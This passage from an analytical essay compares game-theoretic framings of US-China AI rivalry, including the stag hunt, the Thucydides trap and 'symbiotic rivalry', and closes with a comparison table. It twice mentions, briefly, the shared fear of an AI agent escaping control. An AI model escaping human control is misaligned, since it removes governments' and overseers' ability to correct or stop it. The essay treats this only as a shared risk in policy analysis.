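Boris Babic and Brian Wong, philosophers at the University of Hong Kong, object to calling the rivalry a two-player race. In *各国须跳出将AI视为一场竞赛的思维* (2026) ("Countries Must Stop Thinking of AI as a Race"), they say that runners in a race compete for something that only one of them can enjoy and that neither can keep from the other. AI models are nearly the reverse, since OpenAI can shut out Chinese users, while one person's use of DeepSeek's open models doesn't stop anyone else from running them. Babic and Wong therefore prefer the stag hunt, in which the "stag" is partly avoiding dangerous mistakes and partly profiting from trade. They add that a two-player race leaves out the ambitions of France, India, Israel and Saudi Arabia.

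Their conclusion is more persuasive than the argument for it. Whether two countries are in a stag hunt depends on what each gains and loses, not on whether they can both use the same software. Both can run DeepSeek, but only one can have the stronger army, and a chip sold to one is not available to the other. The stag hunt fits accidents well, because neither country profits when an AI agent escapes, but it fits military AI much less well.

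The *Thucydides trap* includes a shift in power over time, which both games lack. Thucydides blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Athens' growing power and the fear this caused in Sparta, and the political scientist Graham Allison has applied the idea to China and the United States. Cai Cuihong thinks AI partly eases the trap, but first explains how AI makes it worse. AI can shift the balance of power within years instead of decades, and a rival's models are harder to assess than its missiles. Countries can also easily turn civilian advances into military ones, so each has reason to fear that it is running out of time to act.

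Cai counters that several things hold the rivals back. No country can make advanced AI alone, because the chip industry is spread across several countries. China is also that industry's largest market. Both governments fear AI that escapes control, and both signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI's risks. Researchers in the two countries still share code and tests, which gives each side a more realistic idea of the other's abilities. Power is also spread among companies that no government fully controls. Cai calls the result "symbiotic rivalry" (共生性竞争), in which competition stays fierce but each side has reasons not to wreck the system they share.

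Her own evidence shows that mutual dependence is a fragile restraint. The United States and its allies control more than 90 per cent of the supply of advanced chipmaking equipment, and Washington has used that control to pressure China. China has responded by building its own chips, which makes Washington more anxious. If both continue, they will depend on each other less every year, and the restraint will weaken. The shared danger from AI would remain, and it is probably the stronger part of her argument.

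Of these pictures, only the dark forest has assumptions that rule out cooperation. The others make it difficult for different reasons, so they suggest different remedies.

| Picture | What it brings out | What it hides | What it suggests doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark forest | Doubt about intentions, sudden progress | Trade, talks and a shared danger from AI | Hide or strike |
| Two-player race | Speed and who is ahead | What the prize is, and everyone else | Go faster |
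| Prisoner's dilemma | The temptation to cheat even a trusted partner | Cases in which both would rather hold back | Inspect and penalise |
| Stag hunt | Gains that need both sides | Goals that really do conflict | Reassure |
| Thucydides trap | Fear of being overtaken | Companies and mutual dependence | Manage the change in power |
| Symbiotic rivalry | Supply chains and common risks | Dependence used as a weapon | Compete without cutting ties |
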